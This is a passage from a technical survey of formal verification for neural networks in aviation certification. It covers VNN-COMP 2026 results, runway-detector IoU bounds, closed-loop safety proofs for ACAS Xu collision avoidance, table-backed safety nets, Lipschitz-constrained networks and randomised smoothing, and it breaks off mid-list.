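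Such a network represents each variable by an input between 0 and 1. The clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" gets the score s = x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃, and ReLU(1 − s) is zero exactly when s is at least 1. Setting every input to 0.5 would satisfy all the clauses without making any variable true or false, so the network also computes x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. An input that makes all these quantities zero is a solution to the original problem. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore be used to solve every problem in NP quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

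This result is about the worst case. A network with 50 ReLUs that can each be on or off has up to 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) activation patterns, but a good verifier rules out most of them in large groups.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines bounds that are fast to compute with exact splitting. The verifier first computes linear bounds for the whole region. If they prove the condition, it stops. If some trial input breaks the condition, it returns that input. Otherwise it splits the problem in two and does the same for each part.

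For the function that levels off at 0.5, one split at x = 0 is enough to prove y ≤ 0.6. On the left, both ReLUs are zero. On the right, ReLU(x) is x, and the bound with α = 1 becomes x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

The verifier can split the problem by dividing an input's range or by handling a ReLU's active and inactive cases separately. Halving every input range once produces 32 boxes for five inputs but 2^262,144 boxes for the runway camera, so verifiers for image networks mostly split on ReLUs. Once they have fixed every ReLU as active or inactive, the remaining problem is linear and can be solved exactly. The procedure is therefore complete, but it may take too long to be practical.

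### What current verifiers can settle

The annual VNN-COMP competition gives the best public comparison of these tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that eleven teams entered 13 tools, which the organisers ran on rented computers of equal cost. The regular track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances, each with one network, one property and a time limit. For most benchmarks, the time limits added up to at most six hours. The limit was 20 seconds for each of 1,080 small text-classification instances and averaged 20 minutes for 18 instances on VGGNet-16, a large image classifier.

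The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 instances (94%), 1,982 of them with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Vibecheck settled 92%, PyRAT 79% and NeuralSAT 78%. α,β-CROWN had also come first among the seven tools that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked a year earlier. Its 2026 results varied widely between benchmarks:

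| Benchmark | Inputs | Average time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 4 | 900 s | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Remaining useful life of aircraft parts | 400–800 | 348 s | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | 8,112 | 300 s | 66 | 0 | 6 |
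| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 150,528 | 1,200 s | 18 | 0 | 0 |

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGGNet-16, which has 138 million weights, partly because some of those properties let only a single pixel change. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 weights but contain many operations that straight lines approximate poorly, and α,β-CROWN did not settle 77 of their 200 instances.

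The 94% depends on which instances the benchmarks include, so it does not estimate the chance that a verifier will settle a property of an aviation network. Almost a third of the instances are text-classification tasks, and α,β-CROWN settled all of them. Without them, its share falls to 91%. For the vision transformers, the benchmark designers removed images for which a simple bound could already prove the property and images on which a strong search had found a counterexample.

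These results overturn part of an objection by Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), who described formal verifiers in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* as slow, limited to small ReLU networks and unable to scale to real aerospace models. Verifiers now handle residual networks, some small transformers and a classifier with 138 million weights. Durand and colleagues, two of whom worked at the autonomous-flight company Xwing, also objected that most methods concentrate on pixel noise and miss changes in brightness or scale. Most of the competition's image benchmarks still have that weakness.

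### Wrong answers

A tool in VNN-COMP gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one. In 2026 the organisers counted 1,135 incorrect results on the regular track. This count includes missing counterexamples, so it overstates the number of false proofs. Agate accounted for 955 of the incorrect results, and its developer reports that a late bug corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum had 58. The winner had one, on a benchmark designed to hide counterexamples from standard searches. Vibecheck had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code.

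A tool with no recorded errors may still be unsound, because the organisers usually do not know the correct answer and accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. The tool ACT claimed proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances and received full marks, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT's additional claims may be correct, but the scoring cannot confirm them, and ACT had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks.

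SobolBox samples the network's outputs, searches for extreme values and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. This does not prove the property, and the tool's developer acknowledges that the method is unsound. It still gave the same answers as the sound tools on all 60 taxiing instances, because sampling works well when a network has only four inputs.

An applicant can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is harder to check because it rests on thousands of intermediate bounds. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, although computers round. Some researchers are developing verifiers that write out a proof for a separate, simpler program to check. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal, so an applicant today would need other grounds for trusting a verifier, such as agreement between independently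 written verifiers.

### ForMuLA and the remaining-useful-life estimator

EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace studied these methods for aviation in ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance), a project that reported in 2023. According to EASA, the project aimed to find opportunities to use formal methods in the design assurance of machine-learning systems, and it addressed the objectives on the stability of the trained model and of the learning algorithm. Formal verification suits the trained model better than the learning algorithm, because a verifier analyses a single network with fixed weights.

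The project's industrial example was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from readings taken by several sensors at successive moments. Airlines could use the estimate to replace parts only when necessary, and an airborne version could show pilots the condition of a component during flight.

Collins Aerospace also gave VNN-COMP three networks for this task and three kinds of property. Robustness properties vary 2 to 16 input values by 5% to 40% and limit how much the estimate may change. Monotonicity properties shift readings by 5% to 20% and require the estimate to move in the expected direction. For example, if higher vibration means more wear, raising the vibration reading should not lengthen the predicted life. "If-then" properties require the estimate to fall within an expected range whenever the inputs are within given ranges.

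Monotonicity is useful for assurance because it comes from engineering knowledge rather than from labelled data. An engineer can tell that an estimate of a bearing's life moved the wrong way without knowing how long the bearing would have lasted. A network can also satisfy a loose robustness limit and still break monotonicity, since a small change in the wrong direction may stay within the tolerance.

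In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 instances within the time limits, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to the other 17. The verification methods therefore worked well on networks of this size (60,000 to 262,000 weights), although the networks violated 27% of the properties. An eighth tool, CORA, proved the same 45 properties but found none of the 17 counterexamples, which shows why developers usually run a counterexample search alongside the proof method.

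### Runway detectors

Verifying an object detector takes an extra step, because the useful condition concerns the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, not a single output of the network. In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA apply interval propagation to the usual overlap score, intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

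Applying interval arithmetic carelessly to the IoU formula gives a loose bound. Suppose the true box around a runway is 60 pixels wide and 20 high, an area of 1,200 square pixels, and a verifier has proved that each edge of the predicted box lies within three pixels of the true edge. The shared area could be as small as 54 × 14 = 756 square pixels, and the predicted box could be as large as 66 × 26 = 1,716. Treating these extremes as if they could occur together gives a total area of up to 1,716 + 1,200 − 756 = 2,160, so the guaranteed IoU is only 756/2,160 = 0.35.

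No single box has both the smallest shared area and the largest total area. Comparing the extreme positions of the edges shows that the worst box is three pixels short on every side. It lies inside the true box, so its IoU is 756/1,200 = 0.63. With the common threshold of 0.5, only the careful calculation proves the property, although both calculations use the same limits on the network's outputs. Cohen and colleagues tested their method on runway images from landing approaches and on handwritten digits, and report that it outperformed a plain interval version.

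The same edge error matters much more for a distant runway. If the true box is 7 pixels by 4, an error of one pixel at each edge can reduce the IoU to 10/28 = 0.36. The limits an applicant has to prove therefore tighten with distance, as test tolerances do.

The object-detection benchmark in VNN-COMP sets an easier condition. It requires at least one box to keep identifying the same object with enough confidence, but sets no minimum overlap with the true box. The images are only 52 pixels square, and the designers replaced most of the original YOLO detector with a much smaller network. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 properties, which is encouraging, but a landing system must also locate the runway, which these properties do not cover.

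For networks with larger inputs, tools have so far mainly found counterexamples. In the competition's extended track, four tools refuted all six properties of a Collins Aerospace benchmark whose network had about 1.2 million inputs. Refuting a property takes only one successful search, while a proof has to account for every possible combination of pixel changes.

### The gaps between local proofs

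A very slight camera movement is enough to take an image outside the region a proof covers. At a runway edge with a contrast of 100 grey levels, a turn of about 0.003 degrees shifts the image by 0.02 pixels, which changes an edge pixel by two grey levels. Even the next frame of the same landing approach will usually fall outside the region.

This is the main objection to relying on such proofs for LM-12, and it supports EASA's caution that formal methods are so far limited to local evaluations. Faster verifiers can prove the property for more regions, but they close the gaps between regions only if the number of regions needed is manageable.

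Regions based on camera movement correspond better to real disturbances, but they can also be very small. In VNN-COMP's MetaRoom benchmark, designed for indoor robots, a typical region allows the camera to turn by 0.00025 degrees in either direction. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 properties. With regions that small, covering one degree of rotation from a single camera position would take 2,000 proofs, and covering one degree in each of three angles would take 8 billion. Part of the difficulty is that the benchmark converts movement into separate limits for each pixel, so the verifier must also consider images in which pixels change independently, which no camera movement could produce.

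Local proofs are still useful for estimating how often a model is stable. If a verifier proves stability around each of 950 out of 1,000 randomly chosen test images, the model should also be stable around roughly 95% of new images from the same source. This result is stronger than the corresponding one from a gradient search, but it only estimates the share of stable images and does not identify the conditions in which the unstable ones occur.

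### Covering a whole domain

The objection is much weaker for functions with few inputs, because a verifier can divide their whole domain into boxes and check each one. With five inputs and ten slices of each, there are 100,000 boxes. At one second per box, the proof takes about 28 hours on one machine. Branch and bound usually needs far fewer boxes, since it keeps them large where the function is simple and splits them only where the bounds are too loose. Twenty inputs sliced the same way would give 10²⁰ boxes, so the approach depends heavily on the number of inputs. Small collision-avoidance networks with five inputs are the best-known aviation candidates.

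The VNN-COMP benchmark cersyve applies this approach to control systems with two to six state variables. Each network includes a safety certificate, a function that marks states from which the controller should keep the system safe. The verifier must check, over the entire bounded state space, that every marked state respects the safety limits and that the system never leaves the marked set. Three tools settled all 12 instances, with six proofs and six counterexamples. The proofs cover every state in that space rather than a sample, but they rely on the benchmark's model of how the system moves.

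The same approach sometimes works for image networks when a generator, a second network that produces an image from a few numbers, supplies the input. The taxiing controller in the table is an example. The four inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier analyses the generator and the controller as one network, so it considers only images that the generator can produce. This makes the problem small enough to solve, but the proof does not apply to a real camera image that the generator cannot reproduce, such as one with an unfamiliar reflection on wet asphalt.

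A proof over a whole domain also requires a condition that can be stated for every input in it. A local proof takes the correct answer from a labelled image, but no formula gives the correct runway corners for an arbitrary image. An applicant would therefore need conditions that do not depend on labels, such as monotonicity or a limit on how fast the output may change. Stability cannot hold everywhere for a network that chooses between classes. If the network labels one image "runway" and another "taxiway", its label must change somewhere along a gradual blend between them, so two almost identical images will receive different labels. An applicant could require stability only away from the boundaries between classes, but would then have to define which images count as ambiguous.

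## Collision-avoidance networks: from proofs about a network to proofs about encounters

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it takes the position of a nearby aircraft (the intruder) relative to its own (the ownship) and advises the remote pilot whether to turn. Researchers have tested more proof methods on its prototype networks than on any other airborne application, because the networks are small and a near collision is easy to define. In most of this work, a near collision means two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

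### A table compressed into networks

The designers of ACAS Xu did not write its turning rules by hand. They modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each advisory leads to several possible next states with known probabilities. They set a large penalty for near collisions and smaller ones for alerts and changes of direction. A computer then calculated a score $Q$ for every advisory $a$ in every state $s$ on a grid, by repeatedly applying

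$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $R$ is the immediate reward or penalty, $T$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$, and γ discounts later rewards. The system looks up the current state in the resulting table and issues the advisory with the best score.

A state has seven variables: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading, the two aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left or right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left or right (3 degrees per second). *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the table needs over 2 GB of memory, which is a concern for certified aircraft computers.

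The prototype replaces the table with 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. Each network takes the other five variables as inputs, has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, and outputs a score for each advisory. Each has 13,305 weights and biases. At four bytes per parameter, the 45 networks take about 2.4 MB, roughly a thousandth of the table's size. But the networks only approximate the table, so their advisories may differ from the table's in some states.

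### The ten Reluplex properties

Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, an SMT solver, and used it to check ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Reluplex splits a ReLU into its two cases only when repairs that need less computation fail.

| Property | Networks | Held | Refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
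| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: "clear of conflict" is not the best | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Slower intruder close ahead, flying the same way: "clear of conflict" is not the best | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Near intruder approaching from the left: "strong right" is best | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6. Intruder at least 12,000 feet away and not ahead: "clear of conflict" is best | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
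| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" is best | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Intruder at least 36,000 feet away: "clear of conflict" is best | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two refutations had different causes. For property 8, Reluplex found an input where the network disagreed with the table, which confirmed a fault that simulations had already suggested. Property 2 was a poor requirement, because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so "clear of conflict" can score worst even when the intruder is far away. The researchers decided that this behaviour was acceptable.

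Property 3 covers an intruder directly ahead and flying towards the ownship. With distance ρ in feet, bearing θ and relative heading ψ in radians, and speeds in feet per second, its conditions are

$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad -0.06 \le \theta \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960$$

Whenever they hold, some turn must have a better score than "clear of conflict". (In these networks, a lower score is better.)

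All 42 networks passed, but this does not show that they prevent collisions. The aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. If they are at the same altitude, they come within 500 feet in less than 0.7 seconds. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship sideways by less than 20 feet. The property is a useful check for absurd outputs, but by the time it applies, a near collision is unavoidable.

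Reluplex's running times are now mainly of historical interest. Reluplex took about 110 hours to prove property 1 for 41 networks and 50 hours to prove property 6 for one network. Since then, α,β-CROWN has proved properties of an image classifier with about 10,000 times as many weights as an ACAS Xu network. Checking the ACAS Xu networks is now a tutorial exercise, and MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks* includes a script that runs α,β-CROWN on the VNN-COMP version of the benchmark.

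### Why correct advisories can still lead to a collision

An advisory changes the ownship's flight path, which changes the network's next input. Suppose a network always commands a turn when an intruder is ahead, but alternates each second between strong left and strong right. Every output satisfies a requirement like property 3, yet the ownship's heading only swings between 0 and 3 degrees. After ten seconds at 600 feet per second, the ownship is about 160 feet to the side of its original path, whereas a steady strong turn would have moved it about 1,500 feet.

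Proving that an encounter is safe requires a closed-loop analysis, which covers the network and the aircraft's motion together. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) performed this analysis on two open systems they built in the style of early ACAS X prototypes. VerticalCAS advises climbs and descents, and HorizontalCAS advises turns.

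The analysis first divides the input space into small cells. For each cell, a verifier determines which advisories the network could issue anywhere inside it. The analysis then marks every cell in which an encounter could begin. For each marked cell and each advisory possible there, it uses the equations of motion to bound where the aircraft could be one second later, and marks every cell that overlaps this region. It repeats this step, also adding cells at the edge of the sensing range where new intruders could appear. If it marks a near-collision cell, the proof fails. If the set of marked cells stops changing and contains no near-collision cell, the system is safe for all future time under the assumed motion.

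For example, suppose a cell contains all states in which a level-flying intruder is 200 to 210 feet above the ownship and the ownship is climbing at 0 to 2 feet per second. If the only possible advisory is to descend, with a downward acceleration of 12.2 feet per second squared, the intruder will be between 204.1 and 216.1 feet above after one second. With cells 10 feet high, the analysis has to mark both the 200–210 and the 210–220 cells as reachable. The next step then starts from the full range of 200 to 220 feet, although some of those positions are impossible. This overestimate can lead the analysis to report a collision that cannot happen, but never to miss a real one.

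### What Julian and Kochenderfer proved

The safety proof for VerticalCAS covers encounters with an intruder in level flight. It held when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but failed at 6. With a difference of 5, the guaranteed separation at the critical moment fell from 390 feet to 101, one foot above the limit.

Delayed pilot responses were more dangerous. With delays of up to three seconds, near collisions became reachable because the network kept reversing its advice. Suppose the intruder is just above and the network advises a descent while the pilot is still following an earlier instruction to climb. The ownship passes above the intruder, so the network now advises a climb, just as the pilot begins to descend. Each advisory suits the aircraft's positions when the network issues it. Adding a rule that blocked a second reversal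 restored the proof.

HorizontalCAS needed stronger assumptions, with the ownship flying at 200 feet per second and the intruder flying in a straight line at 185 feet per second. The analysis used 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time, and proved a separation of at least 1,046 feet. The proof failed when turning was even slightly less predictable. After the researchers retrained the networks on a table with a smaller penalty for alerts, they could prove safety for turn rates that differed from the expected values by up to 0.2 degrees per second, but the retrained networks issued alerts more often.

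They could not prove safety with a position error of up to 5% of the distance, or with two equally fast aircraft. The overestimate may have caused these failures, so they do not show that the system is unsafe. But no controller could pass every version of the equal-speed test, since an intruder at least as fast and agile as the ownship can chase it into a near collision.

### Unsafe encounters in the prototype networks

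In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the 45 original networks across their full range of speeds. They assumed perfect sensors, instant and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. These assumptions favour the system, and they rule out sensor or pilot error as the cause of any failure.

The method works backward from collisions. It first rounds the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they reach the network, so the network has only a finite number of possible inputs. It then divides all near-collision states into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, it calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, runs the network on every grid point in that region, and keeps the points where the network issues the advisory that leads to the collision. It repeats this until no earlier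 states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, where an encounter can begin. If the aircraft get that far apart, the method has found a complete path to a collision, and the researchers replay that path without rounding.

The search usually found a real failure in under a minute. In one case, a slow ownship began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came within range, but this was too late; a longer range might fix it. In a more worrying case, the ownship was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the network turned it back into that path. In a third, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's bearing jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. These are the same direction but opposite ends of the network's input range. The HorizontalCAS networks that Julian and Kochenderfer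 verified avoid this jump because they take the intruder's position as $x$ and $y$ coordinates.

Random simulation would probably have missed some of these cases. When Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters with changing vertical separation, only about seven ended in a near collision, and the ownship flew no faster than 343 feet per second in any of them. The backward search had found a near collision with the ownship flying at 964 feet per second.

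With the ownship limited to speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes. The proof does not apply to the original networks, so a developer relying on it would have to install the rounding step on the aircraft. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft that meet head-on at a combined 2,000 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second, so they could enter and leave it between checks.

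### Checking a network against a proven set of safe actions

Another approach separates the proof about motion from the proof about the network. Researchers first determine which advisories are safe in each state and prove that any controller choosing only among them is safe. A verifier then checks that the network chooses only these advisories. This check concerns single outputs, which verifiers handle well, but together with the first proof it implies that whole encounters are safe.

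Teuber and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, applied this approach to vertical collision-avoidance networks with six hidden layers of 45 neurons. The safe set came from an earlier proof in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. Such a proof can cover the time between advisories, unlike a check made once a second. They found that a network could unsafely command a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute after commanding a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute.

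The approach depends on how well the safe set is chosen. If the set is too cautious, a network may leave it without causing a collision, and the developer then has to investigate a false alarm or prove that a larger set is safe.

### Falling back on the table

Damour, de Grancey and colleagues proposed a hybrid in 2021 that keeps part of the table on board. They divided the state space into boxes along the table's grid lines and used formal verifiers to check whether the network's possible advisories in each box agreed with the table's. Where they could not confirm agreement, they stored the table's entry in a "safety net". In flight, the system checks the safety net first and uses the network only if the current state is not in it. An incomplete verifier is therefore safe to use here, since each "unknown" result only adds an entry to the safety net.

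Their study covered 304,000 boxes, with both speeds fixed and the aircraft at the same altitude. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), built an open version for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. They ran the networks on every grid point rather than verifying boxes, and stored each point where the advisory was wrong. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that the network and the table agreed at about 95% of the points and that the stored entries took up at most 162 kB.

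| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points (total) | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combined system matches the table at every grid point. Between grid points, it rounds to the nearest one, whereas the boxes of the 2021 design cover the continuous space. Grid bearings are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can place an intruder 40,000 feet away over 3,000 feet to the side of its actual position.

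Christensen and colleagues compare their results with a 4 GiB table for the real ACAS X, which covers far more states, so the comparison overstates the memory saving. Their system returns only the best advisory, and a plain list of best advisories, at one byte per grid point, would take about 2 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 35 MiB for VerticalCAS, less than the hybrid in each case. They estimate that a more compact file format would shrink the VerticalCAS hybrid to about 20 MiB. Compression matters more for the real system, because they put the number of states at around 1.2 billion for each part of ACAS Xu. Even one byte per state would then exceed the 512 MB of memory in a current flight management computer. It is still unknown how many exceptions a network would need at that scale, and Christensen and colleagues present their work as a demonstration of the method.

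They argue that the hybrid meets several EASA objectives by construction. This is convincing for LM-04 within the rounded domain, because the developer has checked every possible input and there is no unseen data left to generalise to. It is less convincing for LM-12, because a small sensor error near a boundary between two advisories can change the output even if the network copies the table perfectly.

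A perfect copy of the table also reproduces its mistakes. Teuber and colleagues note that earlier researchers had shown the original ACAS X proposal to be unsafe. An applicant would therefore also need closed-loop evidence about the hybrid. The hybrid's rounded inputs should suit a backward search like Bak and Tran's.

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) also publishes *pyCASX* (2024), software that runs versions of the HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS networks in the flight simulator FlightGear. A simulator can include aircraft behaviour that the proofs simplify, such as gradual turns, but each run tests only one encounter.

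### Few inputs and a reference table

These results depend on conditions that most learned functions do not meet, such as a small number of inputs. HorizontalCAS has only three continuous inputs because both speeds are fixed. Dividing each speed into ten ranges would multiply the number of cells by 100 and increase the processor time from 227 hours to about 22,700.

The table is just as important because it gives the right answer at every grid point, so a developer can measure every error of the network and store a correction. The runway network has no such reference, so no stored answer is available for a new image.

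A closed-loop proof also requires a way to determine the network's next input after the aircraft moves. In collision avoidance, a few lines of trigonometry are enough to calculate that input from the aircraft's new positions. When the input is a camera image, it depends on the runway, the light, the weather and the lens, and no equation predicts it exactly. A proof for a landing system would have to rely on a model of the camera's view, such as the image generator in the VNN-COMP taxiing benchmark.

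## Models built with a guaranteed limit on sensitivity

A developer can also restrict the model, or the way the system uses it, so that the design guarantees stability without a verifier examining each region separately. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) divides research on robustness to small changes into work that improves models and work that verifies them. A built-in limit does both, because it makes the model less sensitive and also provides the proof of stability.

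### One number for the whole network

A function $F$ is $L$-Lipschitz if, for any two inputs,

$$\|F(x)-F(x')\| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

$L$ limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. (Distances in this section are Euclidean.) A developer who knows $L$ can set ε = $L$δ, and the stability condition of LM-12 then holds for every δ and around every input, including images that nobody has tested. This leaves no gaps like those between local proofs.

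The limit for a network follows from the limits for its layers. If the first layer multiplies any difference by at most $L_1$ and the second by at most $L_2$, then

$$\|f_2(f_1(x))-f_2(f_1(x'))\| \le L_2\,\|f_1(x)-f_1(x')\| \le L_2L_1\,\|x-x'\|$$

and so on through the network. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, the constant is the largest singular value of $W$, which is the most by which $W$ can lengthen any vector. A ReLU never increases a difference, so its constant is 1.

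This product is often far too large. In the small network for |x|, the first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which multiplies the distance between any two inputs by √2. The last layer adds the two numbers, which can multiply distances by another √2. The product is therefore 2, although the true constant of |x| is 1, because the calculation doesn't use the fact that at least one of the two ReLUs outputs zero for every x. With ten such blocks in a row, the bound is 1,024 times too large.

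Developers therefore control the constants during training. The simplest method divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value after every update. If a matrix stretches one direction by 3 and another by 0.5, dividing by 3 leaves factors of 1 and 0.17. The layer now has a constant of 1, but it shrinks differences in the second direction so much that a few such layers in a row leave the output nearly unresponsive to changes in the input. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because, like rotations, they preserve every length.

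*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, describes three ways to obtain such matrices. The first adds a penalty to the loss, which can pull the weights towards orthogonality but does not enforce a strict limit. The second trains unrestricted numbers that a formula converts into an orthogonal matrix, as an angle determines a rotation. The third changes the training step so that it always moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

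The program that calculates $L$ can also be wrong. The usual method for finding the largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early makes $L$ too small and the certified distance too large. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of one published certifier that found exploitable errors of this general kind. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits, but a search found damaging inputs within the certified distance for a larger share. An applicant should therefore use a method that bounds $L$ from above.

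### From the limit to a certified radius

A classifier gives each class a score and returns the class with the highest one. Its margin $M$ is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. If a disturbance changes the scores by a vector $v$, the margin shrinks by at most √2 times the length of $v$. The worst case is when the top score falls and the runner-up rises by the same amount. If the whole score vector is $L$-Lipschitz, an input disturbance of length $d$ changes it by at most $Ld$, so the margin shrinks by at most √2$Ld$. The decision cannot change while this is less than $M$, which gives the certified radius

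$$r = \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

With a margin of 0.8 and $L$ = 1, the radius is about 0.57. The aircraft could calculate the radius for every frame in flight, because the calculation uses only the scores from one ordinary pass through the network. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, gives a version of this rule for other distance measures.

A large margin does not guarantee robustness unless $L$ is known, since multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies both the margin and $L$ by ten. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one small photograph. The ordinary network's margin of 10.2 fell to zero within a distance of 0.07, whereas the Lipschitz network had a certified radius of 0.24. Training must also enlarge the margins, usually with a loss that penalises any margin below $\sqrt{2}L$ times the target radius.

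The radius also applies to wrong answers, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with at least a stated radius.

The runway network outputs positions rather than classes, and it can be accurate only if $L$ is fairly large. At 3,000 metres, a runway 2.5 kilometres long is about ten pixels high in the camera image. Moving it sideways by one pixel changes about 20 edge pixels by 100 grey levels, a distance of 1.75. An accurate network must move each corner by one pixel in response, so $L$ for a single corner is at least 1/1.75 = 0.57. Noise of two grey levels across the whole image has a length of 4.0, so the guarantee allows the corner to move by 2.3 pixels, but the tolerance at this distance is only 0.3 pixels. The bound is this loose because it must also cover disturbances of the same length concentrated on the 20 edge pixels,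 and no training method can tighten it without making the network less accurate.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing leaves the network unrestricted and changes how the system uses it. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common class. The noise is Gaussian, with the same standard deviation σ for every pixel value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the majority class cannot change within the radius

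$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $p$, which must exceed one half, is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy falls in the majority class, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

The proof considers the worst network consistent with $p$. Disturbing the image moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies, and the vote changes fastest when the boundary between the classes is flat and perpendicular to that movement. In that case, the majority class's share of the vote after a movement of length $d$ is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma)$. In the example, the share falls from 99% to 91% at a distance of 0.25, to 63% at 0.5 and to 50% at 0.58, where the majority can change.

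This argument holds for any network, including transformers. Lipschitz methods work poorly on transformers because no finite $L$ holds for a standard attention layer over all inputs. For the runway corners, the system could use the median of the noisy answers instead of a vote. By the same reasoning, a disturbance of length σ cannot move the median outside the range between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the noisy answers for the undisturbed input.

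The certificate is only statistical, because the system estimates $p$ from a sample. If all $n$ copies agree, the lower bound on $p$ is $\alpha^{1/n}$, where α is the accepted probability that the bound is wrong. With α = 0.001, a lower bound of 0.99 requires 688 copies that all agree. If only 100 copies are sampled and all agree, the bound is 0.93, which reduces the radius to 0.38.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) argue in *LipNeXt* that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses. At ten frames per second, that chance allows up to 36 false certificates an hour on average. But when the copies all agree, reducing α from 0.1% to one in a billion takes only about three times as many copies, 2,062 instead of 688.

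Computing time is a more serious obstacle. At ten frames per second, 688 copies per frame mean 6,880 passes through the network every second. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies for each certificate, which took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. An applicant could calculate the certificates on the ground, but the aircraft would still have to run the vote, because the proof does not apply to the underlying network alone. A vote with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, longer than the 0.1 seconds between frames. In 12% of cases, the vote was too close for the system to return an answer.

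Researchers have found several ways to reduce this cost:

- *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) mentions early stopping, which can end the sampling before it reaches a fixed number of copies.
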